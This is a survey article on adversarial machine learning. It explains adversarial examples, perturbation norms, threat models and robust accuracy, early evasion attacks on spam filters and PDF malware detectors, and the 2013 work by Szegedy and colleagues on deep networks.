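# Adversarial attacks and defences in machine learning: the research literature since 2013 and its taxonomies

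## What an adversarial example is and how attacks are measured

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and defences against them. The field grew quickly after two papers on image classifiers, published in 2013 and 2014. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also covers attacks on speech recognition, malware detectors and chatbots.

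The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier developed at Google, labelled a photograph of a panda correctly with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then added a faint, carefully computed pattern, and GoogLeNet labelled the new picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints both pictures, notes that a person sees no difference between them.

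The figure also shows the pattern on its own, as coloured speckle, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out that this version is amplified. The real change to each value was 0.007 on GoogLeNet's input scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Goodfellow explains in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change applies to the 32-bit numbers that enter the network and is too small to alter the 8-bit version used for publication, so the two printed pandas are identical.

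Three public collections of labelled pictures are used throughout this literature. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 0 to 9, each with 784 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. ImageNet, which was used in the panda experiment, contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

Researchers were surprised by how small a change could make a classifier fail, given how much random noise the same kind of model can withstand. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples", compared the two kinds of change on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left digits that people could hardly read, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy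 to 0%. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size, and random noise almost never points in a harmful direction.

### Classifiers, loss and gradients

To a computer, a greyscale image is a list of numbers, one per pixel, and a colour image is a list with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. A classifier is a function that takes such a list, x, and returns a probability for each class. The probabilities add up to 1, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. The function's output for a given x depends on its weights, which are numbers, often millions of them, that are adjusted during training.

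Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how wrong the classifier is on a given image. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. For the original panda, the loss was −ln 0.577, or about 0.55. After the change, the classifier gave "gibbon" a probability of 99.3%, leaving at most 0.7% for "panda", so the loss was at least −ln 0.007, or about 4.96.

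A gradient is a list of slopes. In training, each slope measures how fast the loss would rise if one weight increased slightly. The training procedure moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this over many images. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead, which gives one slope for each pixel value. Suppose the slope is 0.2 for one pixel and −0.1 for its neighbour. Brightening the first by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.002, and darkening the second by 0.01 raises it by about 0.001. Neither change would matter alone, but an image has thousands of pixel values, and an attacker can change them all at once, each in the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the gibbon, does this in a single step.

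### Measuring the size of a change

Without a limit on the change, an attack is trivial: the attacker can replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. Researchers therefore restrict the perturbation, which is the difference between the changed input and the original, and they need a way to measure it. They use norms. For a perturbation v with n entries, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula

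‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. With p = 2 it is the L2 norm, the straight-line distance between the two images. As p grows without limit, the largest entry dominates, and the result is the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. The formula does not work at p = 0, so the L0 norm is defined separately as the number of pixels that changed.

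As an example, a greyscale image has four pixels with values 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, where 0 is black and 1 is white. An attacker raises the first pixel to 0.8 and lowers the third to 0.4, so the perturbation is (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). The table gives all four norms for this perturbation and, for comparison, for one that changes every pixel value by 0.25.

| Norm | Perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | Every pixel moved by 0.25 |
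|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 pixels | 4 pixels |
| L1 | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 |
| L2 | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | √(4 × 0.0625) = 0.5 |
| L-infinity | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The two changes are equally large in L2. A limit of 0.3 on L-infinity permits only the second, and a limit of two pixels on L0 permits only the first. The right norm depends on the purpose of the limit. If the aim is to keep a change invisible, Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm perfectly matches human perception, and they decline to choose between them. Szegedy and colleagues measured their changes in L2. Goodfellow and colleagues preferred L-infinity, arguing that a classifier should ignore any change smaller than the precision of the image.

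The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen norm. The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L-infinity, which many papers write as 0.031. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker raise or lower every value at the same time by up to eight levels. A budget means little without its norm, because the same change has a different size under each norm. If every pixel of an MNIST image moves by 8/255, the L-infinity norm of the change is 0.031, but the L2 norm is 0.88 and the L1 norm is 24.6.

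Budgets also differ between datasets. On MNIST, researchers commonly use 0.3, or about 76 brightness levels. A change that large would be obvious in a photograph, but people can still read the MNIST digits because they are nearly pure black and white. Some networks fail at far smaller budgets. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, give wrong answers by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel.

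### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

The budget is one part of a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a defence without a threat model is not a scientific claim, because either no experiment could refute it or any experiment could.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for one that the attacker has chosen. The panda example is untargeted, because the formula that Goodfellow and colleagues give raises the loss for the correct label and contains no other label, such as "gibbon". OpenAI's summary of the experiment makes it sound targeted by describing a perturbation "calculated to make the image be recognized as a gibbon". Targeted attacks are harder, and their difficulty depends on the target, so Carlini and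 Wagner report results for a randomly chosen target, the easiest target and the hardest. In security applications, often only one kind of error helps the attacker. A malware writer, for example, wants a detector to classify the malware as harmless, and gains nothing when the detector flags a harmless program.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs, which may be full probabilities or only the final label. Vassilev and colleagues use "grey-box" for the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the design of a network but not its weights. Most real attackers face conditions closer to the black-box setting. Researchers nonetheless prefer to test defences in the white-box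 setting, following a principle that Carlini and colleagues take from cryptography, that a defence should not rely on its design staying secret. A model that resists an attacker with full knowledge also resists one with less, but not the other way round.

Keeping a model secret gives little protection, because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, a property called transfer. Goodfellow points out that an attacker can therefore train their own model for the same task, make adversarial examples using its gradients, and then use them against a model whose internals they have never seen.

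Attackers' capabilities differ mainly in what they can change. An evasion attack changes the inputs to a model that has already been trained, as in the panda example. A poisoning attack changes the training data so that the model learns something wrong. Most research on adversarial examples studies evasion under a norm budget, which covers only a small part of what an attacker might do. A malware author can change any number of bytes as long as the program still works, and a vandal can rotate a picture, which is a huge change in every norm but a trivial one to a human viewer. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited" but defend them because a model that fails this simple, well-defined test will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions too. That argument seems fair for negative results, but it does not justify treating a good score as proof of safety.

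### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. To measure it, a tester runs the attack on each test image and counts the images for which the attack finds no adversarial example. Images the model misclassifies before the attack count as failures.

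Clean accuracy and robust accuracy rest on different kinds of evidence. Clean accuracy is an average, and a few thousand sample images estimate it well. Robust accuracy depends on the worst case within the budget, which random sampling can easily miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, in which a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. Only a search directed at the fault is likely to find it, and for most networks a complete search would take far too much computation. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, because a better search may succeed on images where the one used failed.

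A model's measured robust accuracy can depend heavily on the attack used. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested about 50 published models. One of them, a CIFAR-10 network from a 2020 paper by Pang and colleagues, had a clean accuracy of 93.52%. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 89.48% against a gradient attack that raises the cross-entropy loss. It was 35.82% against Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients, and 0.00% against a version of the first attack with a different loss function. Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4% for the same network and budget.

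Omitting the budget can be just as misleading. JEM-10's creators had reported that the network had a robust accuracy of 47.6% at 8/255. Croce and Hein's attacks left 9.92% at that budget and 47.97% at 4/255. A reader who saw only the 47.6% and the 47.97%, without the budgets, would conclude that the two evaluations agreed.

Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to plot an attack's success rate against the perturbation budget instead of reporting a single point. The curve can also show whether the attack works properly. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing. If a model still scores well at that budget, the attack is faulty.

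Standard tests have since made scores easier to compare. Croce and Hein combined four different attacks into AutoAttack, which counts an image as robust only if all four fail. RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, ranks models by their scores under AutoAttack. *Auto-ART* (2026) took ten CIFAR-10 models from this ranking, all at 8/255 in L-infinity, with scores from 43.21% to 70.69%. Many papers now also report results under several attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for instance, gives clean accuracy and results under FGSM, a many-step gradient attack run at two lengths, an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's, and AutoAttack. It also states the budget and the step size.

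Clean accuracy belongs in such a list because robust models are usually less accurate than ordinary models on ordinary images. RobustBench contains no ordinary models for comparison, which makes this loss hard to see. *VanillaBench* adds them and finds that the gap in clean accuracy has narrowed over the years but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

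### Adversarial training and generative adversarial networks

The top models in these rankings owe their scores mostly to adversarial training, which means training a model on correctly labelled adversarial examples made against its current state. The name causes confusion because *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced a different idea under a similar name. Ian Goodfellow was first author of both that paper and a paper on adversarial training from the same year.

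A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a method for producing new data that resemble a training set, such as realistic pictures. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into a sample, and another, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a sample is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator's weights to separate real samples from generated ones more reliably and adjusting the generator's weights to make that separation harder. In theory, the process settles when the generated samples follow the same distribution as the real data.

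Adversarial training and GANs are both called adversarial because one side raises a quantity that the other side lowers. Adversarial training usually trains only one network, a classifier, to make it harder to fool. Its opponent is an attack procedure with no weights of its own, which starts from a real image and has to stay within the budget. A GAN trains two networks against each other, with no budget and no need for labels, and its users generally want the generator. Wiyatno and colleagues warn about the overlap in their definition of adversarial training, because writers on GANs use the same phrase for the contest between the two networks. The two ideas are sometimes combined, as in AdvGAN, an attack in their survey that uses a GAN to generate adversarial examples.

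## Attacks on spam filters and malware detectors, 2004 to 2013

Much of the earliest research on evasion attacks concerned spam. Email filters learned from examples which words were typical of spam, and spammers responded by misspelling those words and adding others that were typical of ordinary mail. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described this contest as a game with gains and losses for each side, and worked out the spammer's best move.

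### Why a few words are enough

The filter they attacked, naive Bayes, was the standard choice for spam at the time. It gives every word a weight, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. The weight is positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. Classifiers that add up weighted features are called linear.

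Take an invented filter with a threshold of 0. The table gives the share of messages that contain each word and the weight that follows from it. (Some versions of naive Bayes also count absent words, which this example ignores.)

| Word | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 5% | 0.5% | +2.30 |
| free | 20% | 5% | +1.39 |
| offer | 10% | 5% | +0.69 |
| meeting | 5% | 10% | −0.69 |
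| thanks | 5% | 20% | −1.39 |
| attached | 1% | 8% | −2.08 |
| linguistics | 0.2% | 8% | −3.69 |

A message with "pills", "free" and "offer" scores 4.38, so the filter blocks it. The spammer wants to keep those three words and can only add others. Adding "linguistics" lowers the score to 0.69, and then adding "attached" lowers it to −1.39, so two extra words get the message through. A spammer who started with the weakest word, "meeting", and worked up the list would need all four, because the score after three is still 0.22.

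Changing the highest-weighted words first works because the score is a sum. Changing a given word lowers the score by the same amount whatever else the message contains, so if changing the two highest-weighted words does not get the message past the filter, changing any other two will not either. When some changes cost more than others, the attacker compares them by weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek (2005) showed in *Adversarial Learning* that if features can take any value, the lowest-cost attack on a linear classifier changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost.

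Dalvi and colleagues tested their attack on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. The filter missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, and 408 when the spammer could only replace up to 20 words per message with synonyms.

Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipates the attack. For each incoming message, it works out which other spam messages a spammer would have turned into this one, and adds their probability to the probability that the message is spam. This filter missed 93 messages under the word-adding attack, one fewer than the ordinary filter missed with no attack. The result assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer does not know the filter has changed. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting,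 the filter's performance never settled. The filter stopped treating words the spammer overused as signs of legitimate mail, the spammer dropped them, and the filter then began to treat them as legitimate again.

### Attackers who can only send messages

Lowd and Meek objected that real spammers rarely know a filter's weights. Their attacker can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one delivered message, and changes one into the other, word by word, until the filter's decision changes. The message is then close to the threshold, where adding one more word can show whether that word helps or hurts the message's chance of delivery.

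For filters that record only whether each word is present, Lowd and Meek proved that their search can get a spam message past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. In tests on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the median number of changes was within 17% of the minimum, and the worst was 50% above it. These figures exclude the 16% to 28% of runs in which the search failed at the first step. With a list of 23,000 dictionary words, the attack needed a median of about 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes.

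A companion paper, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, looked for methods that took less effort. It compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which is also linear, but its weights are trained to separate the two classes as well as possible. The table shows how many words had to be added to get half of the blocked spam through.

| Attacker's method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
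|---|---|---|
| Guess from public word counts, no test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
| Find any helpful words by testing | 59 words (3,083 tests) | 20 words (4,262 tests) |
| Find the most helpful words by testing | 29 words (61,982 tests) | 9 words (68,987 tests) |

The guesses used words that are common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already tried them.

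On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same rate of false alarms, but it was much easier to fool once the attacker could test messages against it. Its accuracy came with very large weights on some features. The single most helpful feature took a typical blocked message 63% of the way to the threshold, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter with smaller weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words.

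Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining effective as a defence. After retraining on disguised messages, both filters again blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the test used the same word lists as the retraining, so it is weak evidence that retraining would stop an attacker who looks for new words. Lowd and Meek acknowledged this limit, writing "We assume (and hope!)" that filters can be retrained faster than spammers can find new lists.

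### The belief that nonlinear classifiers were safer

All these attacks rely on a word having the same effect in every message. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so there is no fixed list of good words to find. Biggio and Roli (2017) recall in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that around 2010 it was becoming popular to think that nonlinear classifiers might therefore be harder to evade.

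The best-known evidence for it came from malicious PDF files. Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto (2019), in *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, give two reasons why PDFs suited this research: they were the most dangerous kind of infected document from 2010 to 2014, and they are easy to modify. A PDF is a collection of linked objects labelled with keywords, and anyone can append new objects without rebuilding the file. Removing objects is riskier because it may break the file or the attack hidden in it. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, name this need to preserve the malicious function as one of the main differences between attacking malware detectors and attacking image classifiers.

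Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, built a detector that classifies files by how their objects are linked and ignores the objects' content. They tried several classifiers, including a linear and a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM). An SVM scores a new file by comparing it with selected training files. In the linear version, this reduces to a sum of weights. The nonlinear version makes each comparison with a radial basis function (RBF), which gives a number close to 1 for near-identical files and close to 0 for very different ones.

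Šrndić and Laskov tested the detector against an attacker who knows everything about it but can only add content. They picked the benign file that the RBF classifier was most confident about and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious files. The RBF version then missed 30 malicious files, up from 28. They give this as a success rate of 0.025%, although 2 in 5,000 is 0.04%. The same attack cut the linear version's accuracy to about 50%. They admitted that they had no rigorous explanation, but suggested that the nonlinear transformation was "mathematically hard to invert".

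This attack suits linear classifiers. Copying benign features into a file adds their negative weights to its score, and a linear model always counts these in full. In the RBF version, the copied features help only if the whole file ends up close to benign examples, and the malicious features still in the file can keep it far away. The attacker was assumed to have complete knowledge of the classifier, yet the attack made no use of how the classifier's score changes from one file to another. Biggio and Roli point out that a system's success against an attack not aimed at it is no evidence of how it would perform against stronger attacks.

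### Biggio and colleagues' gradient attack

Šrndić and Laskov presented their detector in February 2013. Later that year, Biggio, Corona and six colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, published an attack designed for nonlinear classifiers in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. The copy of the paper that most readers find online is dated 2017.

The attack requires only the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the file's features, not an inversion. For a linear classifier, this gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every file. For an RBF classifier, it differs from file to file, but an attacker who knows the model can calculate it directly.

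Let g(x) be the classifier's score for a file x, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker solves this problem:

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here d measures the distance between two files, and d_max is what later papers call the perturbation budget. Biggio and colleagues point out that a defender could move the threshold slightly and catch files that score just below zero, so a sensible attacker pushes the score as low as the budget allows.

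Following the gradient can lead to a dead end. A classifier learns its scores from training files, and in regions where there are few or none, the scores are close to arbitrary. The search may get stuck there at a file that still counts as malicious. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term, which they call the mimicry component, and minimised

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate files xᵢ that the attacker has collected. Each file contributes 1 if x is identical to it and less as the distance grows. With h = 10, the value in their PDF experiment, a file 10 units away contributes 0.37 and one 50 units away contributes 0.007. The sum is larger for files that resemble many legitimate ones, and λ sets its weight in the attack. With λ = 0, the attack uses only the classifier's score.

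At each step of the search, the attacker calculates the gradient of F, scales it to length 1 and moves x a fixed distance in the opposite direction. If x is now further than d_max from the original, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the permitted region (projection). The search ends when F stops falling appreciably. Projected gradient descent (PGD), later the standard attack on image classifiers, has the same structure.

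All this requires access to g. Biggio and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the detector's features and type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collects files, submits them to the detector, and trains a substitute, called a surrogate classifier, on the detector's outputs. The attacker then runs the same search on the surrogate and relies on transfer to fool the real detector.

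### What happened to the PDF detectors

The experiment used 500 malicious and 500 benign PDFs, split at random into equal training and test sets, with results averaged over five splits. The features were counts of about 100 keywords. The attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 in total, and distance was the number added. Biggio and colleagues set each detector to wrongly flag 0.5% of benign files.

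Linear SVMs almost always failed after 5 to 10 keyword additions. The attack kept adding the keyword whose weight helped it most, usually "/Linearized", until that keyword reached its maximum count, then moved to the next. When the classifier is linear, following the gradient automatically reproduces the spammer's strategy. The RBF classifiers withstood more additions, but they also failed as the number grew.

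Lack of knowledge hardly protected the detectors. With surrogates trained on only 100 files, the attack succeeded almost as often as with full access.

Neural networks seemed much safer at first only because the initial search stalled. The networks had a single layer of hidden units and used an S-shaped function to produce a final score g between 0 and 1. The slope of that function is g(1 − g), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.0001 at a score of 0.9999. For a file that the network confidently labelled malicious, the gradient was therefore almost zero in every direction, and the search stopped after a few steps. The mimicry term still had a slope in these flat regions, and when Biggio and colleagues set λ to 500, the attack succeeded far more often. Researchers later found the same problem with gradients in many proposed defences and named it gradient masking.

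Mimicry also helped against some RBF classifiers, but it made the attack on linear SVMs less efficient, because that attack already worked without it and imitating legitimate files made the attack less direct.

The experiment was small, and it did not retest Šrndić and Laskov's own detector, which used different features and far more data. According to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all. In *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013) defeated several structure-based detectors with a separate method, which they called reverse mimicry. By the end of 2013, the case that nonlinearity alone gives protection was weak.

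### The dispute over when the field began

Biggio and Roli date research on adversarial examples to 2004, with the work of Dalvi and colleagues. They also mention earlier work by Matsumoto and colleagues, who fooled fingerprint readers with artificial fingers. Many papers on deep networks treat the later work of Szegedy and colleagues as the start, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception. Barreno and colleagues published a classification of attacks in 2006, and by 2007 the subject had a workshop at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

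Biggio and Roli also list ideas that they believe deep-learning researchers rediscovered:

- Attacking a surrogate and transferring the result, which later broke a defence called distillation, was in the 2013 PDF paper.
- Many-step gradient attacks with projection were in the same paper.
- Adversarial training resembles the filter of Dalvi and colleagues, which also prepares for simulated attacks.
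- High-confidence attacks, which Carlini and Wagner used to break several defences, follow the 2013 formulation.

Biggio and Roli, who wrote this list, also co-wrote the 2013 paper, so they have a stake in the matter. The first two items are correct. The third is less exact, since the 2004 filter recalculates probabilities for one assumed attacker strategy, while adversarial training keeps generating new attacks on the current model. Biggio and Roli also write that the 2013 work included the first adversarial examples on MNIST digits against nonlinear classifiers, but the digit experiment in that paper, which turned a 3 into a "7", attacked a linear SVM. The paper's attacks on nonlinear classifiers all used PDFs.

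Biggio and Roli's timeline dates papers by peer-reviewed publication, which puts the paper by Szegedy and colleagues in 2014. The first version of that paper came out in 2013, the same year as the PDF attack, and they describe the two discoveries as parallel.

The work on deep networks differed from these earlier attacks in the size of the change and the kind of model. A reader would notice 20 stray words in an email, and a PDF's keyword counts don't need to look natural. Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep networks for recognising objects in photographs fail after changes that people can barely see, which the spam and PDF results had not implied.

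The two groups also had different aims. Biggio and colleagues were studying detectors that criminals try to evade, while Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks learn. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's classification, and expected that change to be meaningful, such as a different background or object shape.

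Because of this difference in purpose, Szegedy and colleagues minimised the distance needed to produce a wrong label, while Biggio and colleagues minimised the score within a fixed distance. In the spam example, the smallest change that evades the filter adds two words and gives a score of −1.39, while a spammer who can add up to four words adds all four and gets −3.47. If the filter's owner lowers the threshold to −2, the first message is blocked and the second still gets through. The extra margin also helps when the attacker works on a surrogate, whose threshold is unlikely to match the real one exactly.

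Biggio and Roli conclude that high-confidence attacks are the right way to test security, and that smallest-change attacks measure only a model's sensitivity, giving guarantees about an average change and not the worst case. This criticism is fair if researchers report only the average distance. But if they record the smallest successful change for every input, they can count how many fall within a given budget, which gives the evasion rate at that budget. For a fixed model that the attacker knows completely, the two approaches then measure the same thing. They measure different things when the defender can adjust the threshold or the attacker has to rely on a surrogate, as was usual with spam filters and malware detectors.

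## The 2013 discovery in deep networks by Szegedy and colleagues

Szegedy and colleagues posted the first version of *Intriguing properties of neural networks* on 21 December 2013. The paper examines whether individual units in deep networks have a meaning and whether the networks' predictions stay the same when the input changes slightly. Its findings on the second question made it famous. The machine learning conference ICLR (2024) named it runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences.

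A unit is one of the numbers that a network calculates in an intermediate layer. Researchers often interpreted a unit by collecting the images that gave it the highest values. If most showed white flowers, the unit seemed to detect white flowers. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random combinations of all the units in a layer, and the resulting images seemed to have just as much in common. One random combination picked out white dogs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the layer as a whole and not in its single units. But they judged the similarity of the images by eye, and Shalizi (2014), in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, objected that people are very good at finding themes in random collections. He asked how much meaning people would see in images drawn at random, a comparison that Szegedy and colleagues did not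 make.

### The smoothness assumption

Two photographs of the same car from different angles differ in almost every pixel, but a good classifier has to give both the same label. Researchers argued that deep networks were good at generalising across images that differ this much. They took for granted that a network that classifies an image correctly should also classify correctly every image almost identical to it. Szegedy and colleagues call this a smoothness assumption and note that it underlies many kernel methods, a family that includes the RBF classifiers used on PDFs.

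High accuracy on test images does not confirm the assumption, because a test set contains hardly any near-copies of the same picture. Shalizi adds that training does not require smoothness either. It optimises for correct answers on the training images, which have wide gaps around them, so a network that behaves erratically in the gaps is "doing exactly what it's designed to do".

### Finding the smallest change

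The attack looks for the nearest image that the network gives a chosen wrong label. Let x be the original image, r the perturbation, l the chosen label and f(x) the label that the network gives to x. The problem is then:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

The condition on the label makes this hard to solve. A label jumps from one class to another, so it has no slope that could guide a search. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty:

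minimise c‖r‖₂ + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

The loss is low when the network gives label l a high probability, and it changes gradually with the pixels. The constant c sets how heavily the search penalises distance from the original image. If c is too high, the search barely changes the image and the label stays the same, while a value that is too low lets the search change the image more than it needs to.

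An invented classifier with one pixel and two labels shows the effect. It initially gives the target label a probability of 27%, and raising the pixel's value by 0.1 would bring that to 50%, where the label changes. The table gives the solution of the penalty problem for four values of c.

| c | Change to the pixel | Probability of the target label | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.21 | 75% | succeeds |
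| 4.5 | 0.12 | 55% | succeeds |
| 6 | 0.06 | 40% | fails |
| 8 | 0 | 27% | fails |

Values of c just under 5 give the smallest change that works, slightly more than 0.1. The attacker does not know the right c in advance and has to search for it. The paper describes a search for the minimum c, but with the formula as printed, the largest c that still succeeds gives the smallest change.

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, rebuilt the attack and detailed how they searched for its constant. They multiplied the loss by the constant instead of the distance, so they wanted the smallest value that works. They started with a tiny value and doubled it until the attack succeeded. Then they repeatedly tried the midpoint between the highest value known to fail and the lowest known to succeed, until the two were nearly equal.

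### Box-constrained L-BFGS

For each value of c, an algorithm called L-BFGS solves the penalty problem. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, which doesn't determine how far to step. A method that also uses the curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes, can estimate where the minimum lies and reach it in far fewer steps. But a full description of the curvature needs one number for every pair of pixel values. That is about 615,000 numbers for an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, and more than 21 billion for the ImageNet classifier that Tabacof and Valle attacked, which takes 146,523 values.

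BFGS, named after its inventors Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, estimates the curvature from how the gradient changed between earlier steps. The L in L-BFGS stands for limited memory. The algorithm keeps only the most recent steps (15 in Tabacof and Valle's version), without storing the full table of curvature estimates. The box-constrained form keeps every pixel within its permitted range.

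Tabacof and Valle point out that methods like L-BFGS suit this problem because an attacker adjusts only the pixels, while training may adjust hundreds of millions of weights. The attack is still slow because each value of c needs its own run of L-BFGS, with up to 150 steps in their version, and every step needs at least one gradient from the network.

According to Szegedy and colleagues, the penalty method would find the smallest successful change exactly if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no local minimum above the lowest point). A deep network's loss is not convex, so a smaller successful change than the one found may exist.

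### Every image they tried

Szegedy and colleagues tested three groups of networks. The first was AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The second was QuocNet, which had about a billion weights and had learned from some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. They added a classifier on top of it that separated cars from everything else. The third group consisted of small networks and linear classifiers for MNIST. For every image they tried on each of these networks, the attack found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original, although they describe part of this evidence as informal.

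The paper shows altered images of various objects, all of which AlexNet labels "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues state that they chose the examples at random. They measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel value, or the L2 norm of the change divided by the square root of the number of values. The average over 64 AlexNet images was 0.0065, about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

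The MNIST networks needed about ten times as much distortion per pixel as AlexNet. The figure was 0.058 for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units and 0.0065 for AlexNet. But AlexNet's input has far more values, about 150,000, so its total distortion was larger, with an L2 norm of about 2.5 compared with 1.6 for the MNIST network. The per-pixel figures therefore do not show that the MNIST networks were ten times as robust.

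Linear classifiers were also vulnerable. Fooling one trained with light weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, took an average distortion of 0.062. Very heavy weight decay raised this to 0.14, but that classifier misclassified 20% of ordinary test digits. Goodfellow and colleagues later complained that people often treated adversarial examples as a flaw specific to deep networks, even though linear classifiers have the same problem.

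### Transfer between models

Random noise did far less harm than a much smaller adversarial change, so sensitivity to noise could not be the explanation. Szegedy and colleagues next examined whether each network's weak spots were unique to it. They made adversarial examples from MNIST training images for six models and tested each set on the other five.

The table gives the share of images each model misclassified. "Weak", "medium" and "strong" describe the weight decay of three linear classifiers, and "100-100" and "200-200" give the sizes of the hidden layers in two networks. The autoencoder model is a linear classifier that uses features a network learned by reconstructing images. The first row gives the errors on unaltered images and comes from a separate table in the paper.

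| Changes made for | Distortion | Weak | Medium | Strong | 100-100 | 200-200 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |
| Weak | 0.062 | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Medium | 0.1 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Strong | 0.14 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100-100 | 0.058 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
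| 200-200 | 0.065 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
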